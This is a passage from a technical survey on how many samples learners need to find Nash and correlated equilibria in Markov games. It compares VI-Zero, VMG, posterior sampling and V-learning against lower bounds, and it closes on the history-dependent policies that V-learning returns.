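H⁴SAB log N / ε² episodes,

plus the same second term as for Nash-VI. That is a factor of H more than Nash-VI, because the learner cannot estimate the variance of values it does not know yet. But running Nash-VI separately for each reward function costs N times its rate, so for a ten-step game VI-Zero needs fewer episodes once there are more than about ten reward functions.

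VI-Zero in effect builds a simulator by playing. The learner can query any entry of the resulting transition table and reuse the table for new tasks. Unlike an oracle's answers, the table is accurate only for states the players can readily reach, so its estimates for a vault that almost never opens stay poor.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a reward-free learner needs at least on the order of H²SAB/ε² episodes. The product AB is therefore unavoidable, as it is for reward-agnostic learners with an oracle, and VI-Zero is optimal up to a factor of H² and logarithmic factors. However, the players ignore rewards while exploring, so their policies during training may be arbitrarily far from equilibrium.

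### Optimism without bonuses

Bonuses are simple when the learner can count visits. If a neural network represents the game, there may be no counts, and it is hard to say how uncertain the network is about a given entry. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, propose an algorithm called VMG that explores by distorting the estimated model instead. Each round works as follows:

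1. The learner computes an equilibrium π of its current model.
2. It refits the model to all the data so far, but adds a reward for models in which the players' best responses to π have high values.
3. It computes each player's best response to π in the new model.
4. The players play one episode with π, and one more for each player in which that player alone switches to the best response.

In the one-shot game above, suppose the current model assigns the untried entry a payoff of 0, so that the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). The players have no data on this entry, so the refit can raise its payoff to 1, which makes a₂ a better response to b₁. Player 1 then switches to a₂, and the players sample the untried entry without computing a bonus.

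Yang and colleagues prove that VMG finds an ε-CCE, or an ε-Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, in about m d²H³/ε² episodes when the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known models with unknown weights. The bound does not depend explicitly on the number of actions, which helps when d is small. A game without this structure needs roughly one weight for each combination of state, joint action and next state, so d² grows with the square of the product of the action counts. For a two-player game the size of the lock, d is about 16 and the bound is two million episodes, compared with 32,000 for the leading term of Nash-VI. Yang and colleagues also average the equilibrium gap over the players, whereas most papers use the largest gain of any player. With ten players, an average gap of ε allows one player to gain 10ε while the other nine gain nothing.

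### Drawing a game at random

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores by random sampling instead of optimism. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible games, updates it by Bayes' rule after each episode, and plays as if a game drawn at random from it were the real one. The drawn games vary most in entries with little data, so the learner eventually draws one in which an untried action looks worth choosing.

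Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, study a version in which each player draws their own game before each episode, solves it, and plays their half of its equilibrium. Their proof uses the fact that, given the history, the drawn game has the same distribution as the real one. On average its equilibrium value therefore equals the real game's, and the players fall short only to the extent that the two games disagree about the entries they visit. The expected regret over K episodes is at most

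37 HS √(ABKH log(SABKH)).

Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the average shortfall thus drops to ε after about H³S²AB/ε² episodes. With both included, a game the size of the lock would need about two billion episodes to reach ε = 0.5. In the experiments, on a grid where a predator chases its prey, regret per episode fell over time and posterior sampling did well against fictitious play, a classical method in which players respond to their opponents' past behaviour.

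This regret compares the reward the players get with the value of the real game, so it does not measure distance from equilibrium. If both players always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, they tie every time and earn exactly the value of the game. Their regret is zero, although either could win every round by switching to paper. Low regret of this kind therefore does not yield an ε-Nash equilibrium, whereas low regret for Nash-VI does.

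*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) bounds the equilibrium gap, but only for one-shot games. The learner draws a single game and takes both players' strategies from it. If the real game has a unique equilibrium, the expected gaps over T rounds add up to order √T, or order log T if the players do not randomise in that equilibrium.

Posterior sampling can still fail against an opponent the learner does not control. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed in 2021 that its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when the opponent's play keeps the learner from finding out the unknown payoffs. Yueh and colleagues prove their bound for any opponent who chooses policies based on the history of play, but they average over games drawn from the learner's prior, and that average can be small even if the method does badly in a particular game.

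## Exploring with one bandit learner per state

Nash-VI and the other methods that learn a model keep a record for every joint action, so the data they need grows with the product of the action counts. In V-learning, each player instead keeps one value for each state and step and chooses actions there with a bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated choices by seeing only the payoff of the action taken. Bai and colleagues introduced V-learning in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games, and Jin and colleagues extended it to any number of players a year later.

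In a game with 100 states, ten steps and ten players with ten actions each, a table of joint-action values has 10¹³ entries. A player running V-learning keeps 1,000 values and 1,000 bandit learners.

### One visit to a state

Player i starts with V_h(s) = H + 1 − h, the most that the remaining steps can pay, and a uniform policy in every state. Each time play reaches state s at step h, the player does the following:

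1. Draw an action from the current policy at s, then observe their own reward r and the next state s′.
2. Add one to t, the number of visits to s at step h, and update the value:
 Ṽ_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) Ṽ_h(s) + α_t [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ]
 V_h(s) ← min{ Ṽ_h(s), H + 1 − h }
3. Give the bandit learner for this state and step the action and its loss, (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′)) / H. The learner returns the policy for the next visit.

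The learning rate and the bonus are

α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t) and β_t = c √(H³ A_i ι / t),

where c is a constant and ι a logarithm. The learning rate is the one in Optimistic Nash Q-learning, which favours recent visits.

The bandit learner uses FTRL, as Q-FTRL does, but it sees the payoff of only one action per visit and has to estimate the losses. The action taken gets its observed loss divided by π(a | s) + γ_t, and every other action gets zero. If a player takes an action only one time in ten, its estimate is about ten times too large on those visits and zero on the rest, which is about right on average. The small number γ_t stops the estimate from exploding when the probability is tiny. The learner averages these estimates with the same weights α_t, calls the result L(a), and sets

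π(a | s) proportional to exp( −η_t L(a) / α_t ), with η_t = γ_t = √( H log A_i / (A_i t) ).

Suppose that in the first episode of the door game, player 1 pushes and player 2 waits. The door stays shut, and the hall at step 2 still has its starting value of 1. Player 1's loss is (2 − 0 − 1)/2 = 0.5 and player 2's is (2 − 0.2 − 1)/2 = 0.4. With η₁ = γ₁ = 0.83, the estimated losses are 0.5/1.33 = 0.375 and 0.4/1.33 = 0.30. At the next visit, player 1 waits with probability 58% and player 2 pushes with probability 56%. Each player is now more likely to choose the action they did not try, because its estimated loss is still zero. Using losses instead of rewards therefore makes the bandit learner explore somewhat, in addition to the exploration that comes from the optimistic values.

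### Why the bandit has to be adversarial

As with Q-FTRL, each player's problem keeps changing because the others are learning too, so the bandit algorithm has to be adversarial, meaning its guarantee holds however the losses change. A player whose algorithm assumed fixed average payoffs might give up on pushing while the partner waits, and never find out that the partner had started to push. In V-learning, the losses would change even if the partner's policy stayed fixed, because they contain V_{h+1}(s′), which starts at its maximum and changes as the players learn about later steps.

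For the learner above, Jin and colleagues prove that after t visits, with high probability, the weighted regret is at most

10 √( H A_i ι / t ),

on a scale where losses lie between 0 and 1. This bound contains the player's own number of actions but not anyone else's, which is how V-learning avoids the product.

Bai and colleagues show that the simpler design of giving each player a single no-regret algorithm for the whole game is unlikely to be computationally efficient. They construct games with two states and two actions per player in which any polynomial-time algorithm with low regret against arbitrary opponents would solve "learning parity with noise", a problem that cryptographers assume is hard. V-learning has a weaker guarantee. Each learner has low regret at its own state, and the players' past policies form an approximate equilibrium when replayed together in the right mixture.

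### From low regret to an equilibrium

After t visits to a state, Ṽ is a weighted average of t past targets, each consisting of a reward, a next-state value and a bonus. Without the bonuses, this average can fall below the value that a player could get by deviating from the output policy, for two reasons. The sampled rewards and next states may have been unlucky, which lowers the average by at most about √(H³ι/t). The best single action may also have beaten the actions that the player chose, which adds a gap of at most H times the regret bound, or about √(H³A_iι/t). The bonuses cover both gaps, so V_h(s) is at least as high as the value of the best deviation. The proof shows this by induction, working backward from the last step.

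The proof also uses a lower value, defined in the same way but with the bonuses subtracted. The players do not have to compute it. As in Nash-VI, the average difference between the two values at the start state bounds how much a player can gain by deviating.

The difference at step h is a weighted average of earlier differences at step h + 1, plus bonuses. Each visit to a state enters the estimate at every later visit, with shrinking weight. Under the learning rate (H + 1)/(H + t), these weights never add up to more than 1 + 1/H, so an error at step h + 1 grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H when it passes to step h, and by at most e ≈ 2.7 over the whole episode. With an ordinary average, the weights of the first visit add up to about 14 after a million visits, so the same argument would only limit the growth to a factor of 14 at every step, or about 3 × 10¹¹ over ten steps.

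What remains is to add up the bonuses. At each step, K episodes spread K visits over S states, so the bonuses total at most about 2√(H³A × SK), where A is the largest of the players' action counts. Over H steps this becomes 2√(H⁵SAK), and dividing by K gives an average gap of order √(H⁵SA/K). That falls to ε after about

H⁵SA/ε² episodes, or H⁶SA/ε² samples.

The sum runs over pairs of state and step, not over joint actions, and A enters only through the bandit's regret.

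V-learning also avoids an extra factor of S, without the special bonus that Nash-VI needed. Bai and colleagues explain that an incremental method uses each sample once, in an update whose next-step value does not depend on that sample, so simple concentration bounds apply directly.

### Rates for three kinds of equilibrium

The table gives the guarantees that Jin and colleagues prove, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses 100 states, ten steps, ten actions per player and ε = 1.

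| Target | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, two-player zero-sum | H⁵SA/ε² | 10⁸ |
| CCE, any number of players | H⁵SA/ε² | 10⁸ |
| Correlated equilibrium, any number of players | H⁵SA²/ε² | 10⁹ |
| Lower bound for all three | H³SA/ε² | 10⁶ |

The number of players appears only inside a logarithm in V-learning's bound. For ten players, the optimistic model-based method from the previous section needs about 10¹⁸ episodes in this game. With two players, V-learning's advantage is smaller, and its leading rate is better than Nash-VI's only if the smaller action set has more than H² actions.

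V-learning's sample complexity depends on the size of the largest action set because every player learns from every transition, whereas Q-FTRL's depends on the sum of the action set sizes. Based on V-learning's rate, Chen and colleagues conjecture that an oracle method can also replace the sum with the maximum.

The constants in the regret bound are large. With H = 10, ten actions and a 5% failure probability, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about 53,000 visits to the same state at the same step.

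A correlated equilibrium costs more because players must also not gain by reacting to their recommendations. The bandit learner then needs low swap regret, which compares its payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with a substitute. With the rock-paper-scissors mediator, for example, no fixed symbol does better than the recommendations, but replacing each recommended symbol with the one that beats it wins every round. To prevent this, each player runs one copy of FTRL for each of their own actions. The copy for action b proposes a distribution q_b over replacements for b, and the player chooses a policy that these replacements leave unchanged:

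π(a) = Σ_b π(b) q_b(a).

The regret bound is √A times larger, so the number of episodes is A times larger.

Other groups reached similar results at about the same time. In *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, Song, Mei and Bai (2022) obtained the same H⁵SA/ε² bound for a CCE, and H⁶SA²/ε² for a correlated equilibrium. They attributed the extra factor of H to a slightly different swap-regret algorithm. Weichao Mao and Tamer Başar used online mirror descent, a relative of FTRL, and needed H⁶SA/ε² episodes for a CCE.

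The number of episodes also scaled as H⁶ in the original V-learning of 2020, because its bandit learners used the learning rate η_t = √(log A_i / (A_i t)), which is right when all t visits count equally. V-learning weights recent visits more heavily, so only about the last t/H visits matter and the learner has to adapt faster. Raising η_t by a factor of √H lowers the regret by a factor of √H and the number of episodes by a factor of H.

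None of these guarantees gives a Nash equilibrium for more than two players, and none could without further assumptions. Song and colleagues recall that learning one can require a number of samples exponential in the number of players, even in a one-shot game with two actions each and noiseless payoffs, so with many players data is an obstacle as well as computing time. They identify Markov potential games as an exception. In these games, when one player deviates, a single function changes by the amount that player gains. For these games, their algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in about Φ H³ S ΣA_i / ε³ episodes, where Φ, the range of that function, is at most H times the number of players.

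### Learning without communication

V-learning is decentralised. Each player observes only the state and their own actions and rewards. Players exchange no messages during training and don't need to know how many others there are. In Nash-VI, a central algorithm solves a linear program at each state and gives the players the joint policy. A V-learning player performs a fixed number of operations and one bandit update for each transition.

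The players must still all run V-learning with the same learning rate and see the state. Because they visit the same states, their visit counts match without any communication. To execute a learned CCE or correlated equilibrium, they also need a common random seed so that everyone replays a policy from the same past episode. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can replay independently.

V-learning has an advantage only when there are several players. With a single player, it is a valid algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning, but it needs H⁵SA/ε² episodes, compared with H⁴SA/ε² for Q-learning and H³SA/ε² for value iteration with a learned model.

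### Where the extra H² comes from

The rate exceeds the lower bound by H², and Jin and colleagues trace each factor of H to one feature of the algorithm.

One factor of H comes from the recency weights, which V-learning needs because early targets are wrong. In the door game, the vault starts with a value of 1 for both players, so the targets from the first visits to the hall make pushing look far better than it is. V-learning stores no transition counts that could be used to correct these targets later, so it has to give old targets less weight, including the accurate ones. For H = 10, a recency-weighted average of 1,000 visits is as precise as an ordinary average of about 170, and for long horizons the reduction in the effective number of visits approaches a factor of H/2. Both the sampling error and the bandit's regret therefore contain √(H³/t), where equal weighting would give √(H²/t).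 With the smaller error, the sum in the proof would give H⁴SA/ε².

The other factor of H comes from a bonus based on the range of the payoffs, which the proof allows to be as large as H at every step. As with the plug-in method, the variances along an episode add up to only H², so a bonus and a regret bound based on the variance could remove this factor. Together the two changes would give a bound of H³SA/ε².

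With an oracle, Q-FTRL avoids both losses, because its targets don't move and its regret bound depends on the variance.

### What single-agent methods have fixed

Single-agent algorithms already avoid both losses. Q-learning with a variance-based bonus reaches H⁴SA/ε², and its only remaining loss comes from the recency weights. Value iteration avoids that loss too, because it stores transition counts. Later versions of Q-learning avoid it without storing counts by using reference values, which Feng and colleagues brought to two-player games. In a game, however, these versions still need an entry for every joint action.

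Neither repair fits V-learning as it stands. In Q-learning, the bonus only has to cover the sampling error for one entry, so Bernstein's inequality is enough. In V-learning, the bonus also has to cover the bandit's regret, so the regret would also have to shrink when payoffs vary little. Bandit feedback makes this hard. Suppose an action always has a loss of 0.5 and the player takes it one time in ten. The estimated loss is about 5 on those visits and 0 on the others, so its standard deviation is 1.5 although the true loss never changes. Jin and colleagues suggest that a more refined regret bound could remove this factor, but they do not prove one. The bound for Q-FTRL does not help, because it assumes that the player sees the payoff of every action.

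The reference method has a different problem. It averages the reference equally over all visits but averages the correction over recent visits. This is harmless when each entry has a fixed joint action, because both averages estimate expectations under the same next-state distribution. A V-learning player records only the state, so the distribution of the next state depends on the policies that all players followed at the time. The two averages then correspond to different mixtures of past policies. The output policy can replay only one mixture, so it would not match both parts of the estimate.

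### When only the total matters

In many applications, a player's reward depends on the other players' actions only through a total, such as the demand for electricity or the traffic on a road. Aggregative Markov games have this reward structure, but their transitions can still depend on the full joint action. Two papers from 2026 adapt V-learning to these games, and both keep the rate of H⁵SA/ε² episodes for a CCE.

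Both build on a variant that replaces the recency weights with stages. The player divides the visits to a state into stages, each about 1 + 1/H times as long as the one before. At the end of a stage, the player sets the value to the unweighted average of that stage's targets plus a bonus, then restarts the bandit learner. The latest stage contains only about one in H + 1 of the visits so far, so using stages discards about as much data as the recency weights do.

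Huang, Mu and Chen (2026), in *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games*, set stage lengths using the observed total. If the total fluctuates a lot, the next stage grows by the full factor of 1 + 1/H, so the player collects more data before changing the value. If it is steady, the next stage grows less. They tested the method on a game in which two fishermen choose between three and five nets over two seasons, and heavy fishing makes a low stock more likely. Each player's reward settled at around 19.2 to 19.5, higher than that of independent Q-learners. These results concern rewards, not equilibrium gaps. The theorem gives no better rate than for games without the aggregative structure.

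Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, make more use of the total. A player who knows their own reward function and sees the total can work out the immediate reward each of their actions would have brought, but sees the next state only for the action they took. The learner therefore has full information about the immediate reward and bandit feedback about the future. It also uses past totals to predict the next round's immediate losses.

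This lowers the error bound for each stage only slightly. With ten steps left, ten actions and a long stage of n visits, the guaranteed reduction is about 4.2√(ι/n), while the ordinary bandit bound can be as large as 190√(ι/n). The reduction is small because the immediate reward is at most 1 out of a possible 10, and the total gives no certain information about the other 9. If players could also predict the next step's value to within a fraction of order 1/√A of the horizon, the stage bound would no longer depend on the number of actions. That is a strong assumption, since the future value depends on transitions that need not have any aggregative structure. The rate for a correlated equilibrium also stays at H⁵SA²/ε².

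Mu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated power grid. Ten households with solar panels share a battery and choose how much electricity to use in each of five periods, and the price rises with total demand. After 20,000 episodes, the gap, meaning the most that any household could gain by deviating from the current policies, was 0.332, on a scale where total reward is at most 5. The gap was 0.364 for stage-based V-learning, 0.358 with only the stage lengths adapted, and 0.372 for the new algorithm without information about total demand, so most of the improvement came from that information. But the gap averaged 0.343 over the whole run, so it fell little during training.

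The theorem covers the mixture of past policies, which had a gap of 0.138. Mu and colleagues do not report this gap for the other algorithms, so the experiment does not show whether the total improves the final output. The game has 39 states per step and three actions per household. For a gap of 0.138, the rate H⁵SA/ε² gives about 19 million episodes before constants and logarithms, nearly a thousand times as many as the run used.

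## How large the gap is, and whether it is real

V-learning's bound contains H⁶, while Q-FTRL's contains H⁴. Nash-VI also achieves H⁴ from play, but its bound contains the product AB. No online method achieves both H⁴ and a sum of action counts, as Q-FTRL does with a generative model. The table compares the best bounds in single transitions, without constants and logarithms.

| | Data | Target | Samples | Holds from |
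|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | either | Nash or CCE | H⁴S · max A_i/ε² | start state or all states |
| Plug-in | oracle | Nash or CCE | H⁴S · ∏A_i/ε², for ε ≤ √H | all states |
| Q-FTRL | oracle | Nash (two-player zero-sum), CCE | H⁴S · ΣA_i/ε² | all states |
| Nash-VI | play | Nash (two-player zero-sum) | H⁴SAB/ε² + H⁴S²AB/ε | start state |
| V-learning | play | Nash (two-player zero-sum), CCE | H⁶S · max A_i/ε² | start state |

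With two players, the sample complexity under a generative model is settled, because Q-FTRL's upper bound is at most twice the lower bound. The remaining uncertainty about the gap is all about learning through interaction.

The play rows do not include Nash equilibria of general-sum games. The best online bound for these, from Liu and colleagues, is H⁴S²∏A_i/ε² episodes, or H⁵S²∏A_i/ε² samples. This is HS times the plug-in bound, which is a factor of 1,000 with 100 states and ten steps.

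Other tables may differ from these rates in their action counts as well as their units. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* lists the multi-player rate of Song and colleagues as H⁶S∏A_i/ε², but their theorem has the largest action count in place of the product. For ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, the misprint raises the rate from 10⁹ samples to 10¹⁸.

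### A lower bound with no exploration in it

Li and colleagues prove the lower bound for a generative model by taking single-agent problems already known to be hard and adding players whose actions have no effect.

A small problem of this kind has one player and 100 lamps. Each episode lasts ten steps and starts at a random lamp, which is lit. The player gets a reward of 1 for every step that the lamp is lit. Of the player's ten actions, nine each put the lamp out with probability 10%, and the other does so with probability 9%. The best action differs from lamp to lamp and from step to step. Once a lamp goes out, it stays out for the rest of the episode.

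A player who never finds a better action earns about 6.51 per episode, and a player who knows every better action earns about 6.78. To tell a 9% risk from a 10% risk, the learner has to try an action about 0.1/0.01² = 1,000 times. There are 100 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations of lamp, step and action, so the learner needs about ten million samples.

The same arithmetic gives the general rate. Suppose the ordinary actions put the lamp out with probability 1/H and the better one with probability 1/H − Δ. Losing the lamp loses a reward of order H, so choosing an ordinary action instead of the better one loses about ΔH at one step and ΔH² over the episode. That loss reaches ε when Δ = ε/H². Distinguishing two probabilities near 1/H that differ by Δ takes about (1/H)/Δ² = H³/ε² samples, so the HSA combinations of step, state and action need about H⁴SA/ε² samples in total.

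An oracle learner can query any lamp at any step, but this barely helps because the lamp is lit for 6.5 of the ten steps on average during play, so about two-thirds of all transitions are already useful. The lamp is still lit at the last step in 39% of episodes. The game is hard only because the actions are similar, and comparing them takes the same number of samples under both protocols.

Because an oracle can simulate play, a lower bound for the oracle also holds for play when the goal is the same. Li and colleagues state their bound for the worst start state, which is a stricter goal than the one used in most papers on online learning. But a learner that takes too few samples misses the better action for most of the lamps, so it also falls short on average over the random starts. The weaker goal therefore lowers the bound by at most a constant factor.

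Li and colleagues turn the single-agent problem into a game by giving the agent's role to player 1, the player with the most actions. The last player receives the negative of player 1's reward, and any players in between receive nothing. Only player 1's actions affect rewards or transitions. In any ε-Nash equilibrium or ε-CCE of this game, player 1 must be within ε of the best single-agent policy, since otherwise player 1 could gain more than ε by deviating. Finding an equilibrium is therefore as hard as solving the single-agent problem. For ε up to a constant fraction of H, every algorithm that draws fewer than a small constant times H⁴S · max A_i/ε² samples fails on some game in the family with probability at least 1/4.

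The lower bound therefore comes from a single agent learning alone. The construction does not include players who learn at the same time or states that are hard to reach, so it cannot show whether either one increases the number of samples needed to learn from interaction.

### One player explores for free

For a single agent, the question has an answer. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that learns from play at the oracle's rate. It is a modified version of Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), a method that estimates the transition probabilities and then plans with the estimates. After K episodes its regret is at most

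min{ √(SAH³K log⁵(SAHK/δ)), HK },

up to a constant, for every K from 1 upward. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, this gives an ε-optimal policy from about H⁴SA/ε² transitions for every ε up to H, and no algorithm can improve on that order.

Proving that the regret bound holds for every K took the most work. According to Chen and colleagues, much of the earlier theory gave sharp guarantees only once the sample size passed an enormous threshold. With 100 states, ten actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound drops below the trivial value HK after 10,000 episodes. That is 100,000 transitions, or about ten for each combination of state, step and action, which is too few to estimate a distribution over 100 next states well. The guarantee therefore becomes informative long before the learner knows the game.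 Nash-VI's bounds become informative only after about 1,000 visits to a combination.

The single-agent result rules out the simplest explanations of the gap in games. A single agent learning through interaction also gets data in an awkward order, with samples that depend on one another and some states that are hard to reach. It still learns at the same rate as with a generative model. If interaction requires more samples in a game, it must be because each player has to explore while the others are also learning.

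Even with a single player, V-learning needs H² times as many samples as the lower bound, and in that case the extra factor is certainly unnecessary. An algorithm's excess over the lower bound is therefore weak evidence about how many samples its protocol requires.

One difference remains even for a single agent. The online guarantee covers the average over start states, while the oracle guarantee covers every start state. With 100 equally likely start states and ten steps, an average gap of 0.1 allows a gap of 10, the largest possible, at one of them.

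### The same game at two sizes

The next table gives the values of the bounds for a two-player zero-sum game with 100 states, ten steps and ε = 1, again without constants and logarithms.

| | Ten actions each | 1,000 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 10⁷ | 10⁹ |
| Q-FTRL (oracle) | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Plug-in (oracle) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Nash-VI (play), leading term | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| Nash-VI (play), both terms | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
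| V-learning (play) | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |

Going by leading terms, the best online method needs five times as many samples as Q-FTRL in the smaller game and 50 times as many in the larger one. The winner also changes. Setting the two online bounds equal gives

H⁴SAB/ε² = H⁶S · max{A, B}/ε², so min{A, B} = H².

With a horizon of H = 10 steps, Nash-VI has the better upper bound when the smaller action set has fewer than H² = 100 actions, and V-learning has the better one when it has more. When Liu and colleagues published Nash-VI in 2021, V-learning's bound was a factor of H larger than it is now, so the crossover was at H³ = 1,000 actions.

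The second term in Nash-VI's bound shifts the crossover substantially. It multiplies the leading term by (1 + Sε), so the Nash-VI and V-learning bounds are equal when min{A, B} × (1 + Sε) = H². With 100 states and ε = 1, V-learning has the lower bound once both players have at least two actions. With ten actions each, Nash-VI has the lower bound only when ε is below about 0.09. At the table's coarse accuracy, V-learning therefore has the better guarantee in both games, and its bound is 50 times Q-FTRL's in each.

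Logarithmic factors can reverse the comparison. V-learning's bound contains a single logarithm, while Q-FTRL's contains a logarithm to the fourth power. With δ = 5% and the unknown constants set to 1, V-learning's guarantee in the smaller game comes to about 3 × 10¹⁰ samples and Q-FTRL's to about 2 × 10¹³, so the stated bound for interaction is several hundred times smaller than the one for the generative model. Q-FTRL's bound is the smaller one only for horizons of more than about 350 steps. A learner with a generative model can simulate episodes and run V-learning on them, so these figures don't imply that interaction needs fewer samples. They show that the published guarantees are a poor measure of what the two kinds of access are worth in a game of moderate length.

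### More than H² players

With many players, the online bound can be the lower one even without logarithms, because Q-FTRL's bound grows with the sum of the action counts and V-learning's only with the largest. For m players with A actions each, the two are

H⁴S · mA/ε² for Q-FTRL and H⁶S · A/ε² for V-learning,

which are equal when m = H². In a ten-step game with 100 states and ε = 1, 200 players with ten actions each need 2 × 10⁹ samples by Q-FTRL's bound and 10⁹ by V-learning's.

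This requires the players to have similar numbers of actions. If one player has 1,000 actions and 199 others have ten each, the sum is 2,990, only about three times the largest count, and Q-FTRL's bound is still about 33 times lower.

For a guarantee from a fixed start, the best oracle bound for a CCE is the smaller of the Q-FTRL and V-learning bounds, because an oracle learner can also run V-learning. If the guarantee has to hold from every state, running V-learning once from each possible start multiplies its samples by S. It then beats Q-FTRL only when there are more than H²S players with equal numbers of actions, which is 10,000 players in this example. With ten actions per player, the same requirement raises Nash-VI's leading term from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰, while the plug-in method covers every state with 10⁸.

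Playing the game can never provide such a guarantee when some states, like the vault in the door game, never occur at step 1. But the more common goal is an equilibrium from the game's actual starting states, and this part of the oracle's advantage does not matter for that goal.

### How much of the gap could be real

For a fixed start, the bounds in the table limit how many more samples a learner needs when it must play the game instead of querying a generative model. Playing never needs fewer samples than querying, which needs at least H⁴S · max A_i/ε². V-learning learns by playing, and it finds a CCE, or a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, with H² times as many samples as this lower bound. Up to logarithms, the ratio between the two sample sizes is therefore between 1 and H², whatever the number of states, actions or players. For two players and small ε, Nash-VI reduces the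 upper bound on the ratio to min{A, B} where that is smaller than H². In the ten-step game with ten actions each, the ratio is at most 100 at ε = 1 and at most about 20 at ε = 0.01.

In a one-shot game, where the horizon H is 1, V-learning matches the lower bound for any number of players. With a single player, MVP matches it at any horizon. Any real gap between interaction and a generative model would therefore have to grow with H and appear only when more than one player has a choice of actions.

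No one has proved that learning through interaction requires more samples than learning with a generative model. For games with finitely many states and actions, the gap is between the upper bounds for the two protocols, and the same lower bound applies to both.

The same pattern holds when the algorithm must learn before the rewards are known. VI-Zero's upper bound for interaction is a factor of H larger than the plug-in method's upper bound with a generative model, and Liu and colleagues' lower bound for interaction is smaller than both.

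Chen and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound with the largest action count is tight, up to logarithms, and call it the fundamental statistical limit of learning equilibria in Markov games. The conjecture has some support, since V-learning already matches the bound's dependence on the actions and Q-FTRL matches its dependence on the horizon. But it appears in a discussion of the generative model, where proving it would only require an algorithm whose sample complexity depends on the largest action count instead of the sum of the players' action counts. Even then, learning through interaction could require up to H² times as many samples.

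An online algorithm that needs H⁴S · max A_i/ε² samples would settle both questions, because a learner with a generative model could run it too. As of December 2026, no such algorithm seems to exist, nor does one with H⁴ and the sum of the action counts instead of the maximum. Huang and colleagues exploit extra structure in the rewards but only match V-learning's rate. Chen and colleagues' November 2026 monograph still describes V-learning's dependence on the horizon as suboptimal.

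A result from the same month does not change the table. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, study one player who faces an arbitrary opponent and cannot see the opponent's actions. They prove a regret of order H^(3/2)S√(AK), where A counts only the player's own actions. Their S counts the states of all steps together, so it corresponds to HS here. The average shortfall therefore falls to ε after H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁶S²A/ε² samples, which is S times V-learning's bound.

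Their regret is also a different quantity from an equilibrium gap. It compares the player's losses with what a single strategy could have guaranteed against every policy the opponent used. Like the regret in the posterior-sampling result of Yueh and colleagues, it can be zero while the players are far from an equilibrium.

With S counted per step, the bound exceeds the single-agent lower bound by a factor of H√S, and Liu, Luo and colleagues do not know whether a sharper analysis would remove that factor or a stronger lower bound would show that it is necessary. A stronger lower bound for self-play would need a new kind of hard game. In the lamp game only one player's choices matter, and MVP shows that no game of that kind can make learning by play require more samples than learning from an oracle. The new game would need at least two players whose choices affect each other, and a horizon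 long enough that what they learn late in the episode changes what they should have tested earlier.

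## Whether the learned policy depends on history

The sample counts so far don't reflect the kind of policy each algorithm returns. Q-FTRL returns a Markov policy, but V-learning returns one that also depends on what happened earlier in the episode. A history-dependent policy takes far more memory to store, and outside two-player zero-sum games, the known ways of learning a Markov policy from play take many more samples.

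### Carrying out V-learning's policy

Jin and colleagues define V-learning's output as a procedure that replays policies from training:

1. Before the episode, draw a training episode k at random from all K.
2. At each step, look up the t visits that the players had made to the current state at that step before episode k.
3. Draw one of these visits, giving the i-th the same weight that it has in the value estimate after t visits.
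4. Set k to the episode of that visit, play the policy used there, and keep this k for the next step.

Suppose the players trained on the door game for 1,000 episodes and now draw episode 800. They visited the hall at step 1 in all 799 earlier episodes, and the weights favour recent visits, so they might next draw episode 760. They play their hall policies from that episode. If the door opens, they draw one of their visits to the vault from before episode 760 and choose sacks with the policies they had at that visit.

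Each draw limits the next one to earlier episodes. After a draw of episode 760, play in the vault comes from the first 759 episodes, but after a draw of episode 50 it comes from the first 49, when the players had barely practised. In a longer game, players may therefore behave differently in the same state depending on how they reached it.

The guarantee would not apply if the players used their latest policies at every state. V-learning's value for the hall is an average of old targets, each of which includes the vault's value at the time. The average therefore describes players who make an old choice in the hall and then play the vault as they would have at that time. The replay procedure pairs old choices with old continuations in the same way.

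Each player stores a policy for every state, step and training episode, which takes HSA_iK numbers. With 100 states, ten steps, ten actions and the 10⁸ episodes that the rate gives for ε = 1, that is 10¹² numbers, while a Markov policy for one player takes 10,000. Storing only the changes would reduce the total to about 10¹⁰, since each episode updates one state per step. With many players, the changes can take less space than a correlated Markov policy. For ten such players, a table of that policy has 10¹³ entries, while the changes for all ten take about 10¹¹ numbers.

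For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues get a Markov policy by changing the algorithm so that a state's value estimate never rises. With high probability the estimates stay above the game's unique equilibrium value, so each drop brings them closer to it. Each player then returns a weighted average of their past policies at each state. The rate remains H⁵SA/ε² episodes, but the players have to tell each other at the end when their values last fell. The method doesn't work in general-sum games because they have no unique value.

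### Learning backward from play

Q-FTRL gets a Markov policy by learning backward from the last step. To do the same through play, a learner must already know how to reach the late states. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang solved this problem in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* with SPoCMAR, the first algorithm to learn a Markov CCE from play without a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of players.

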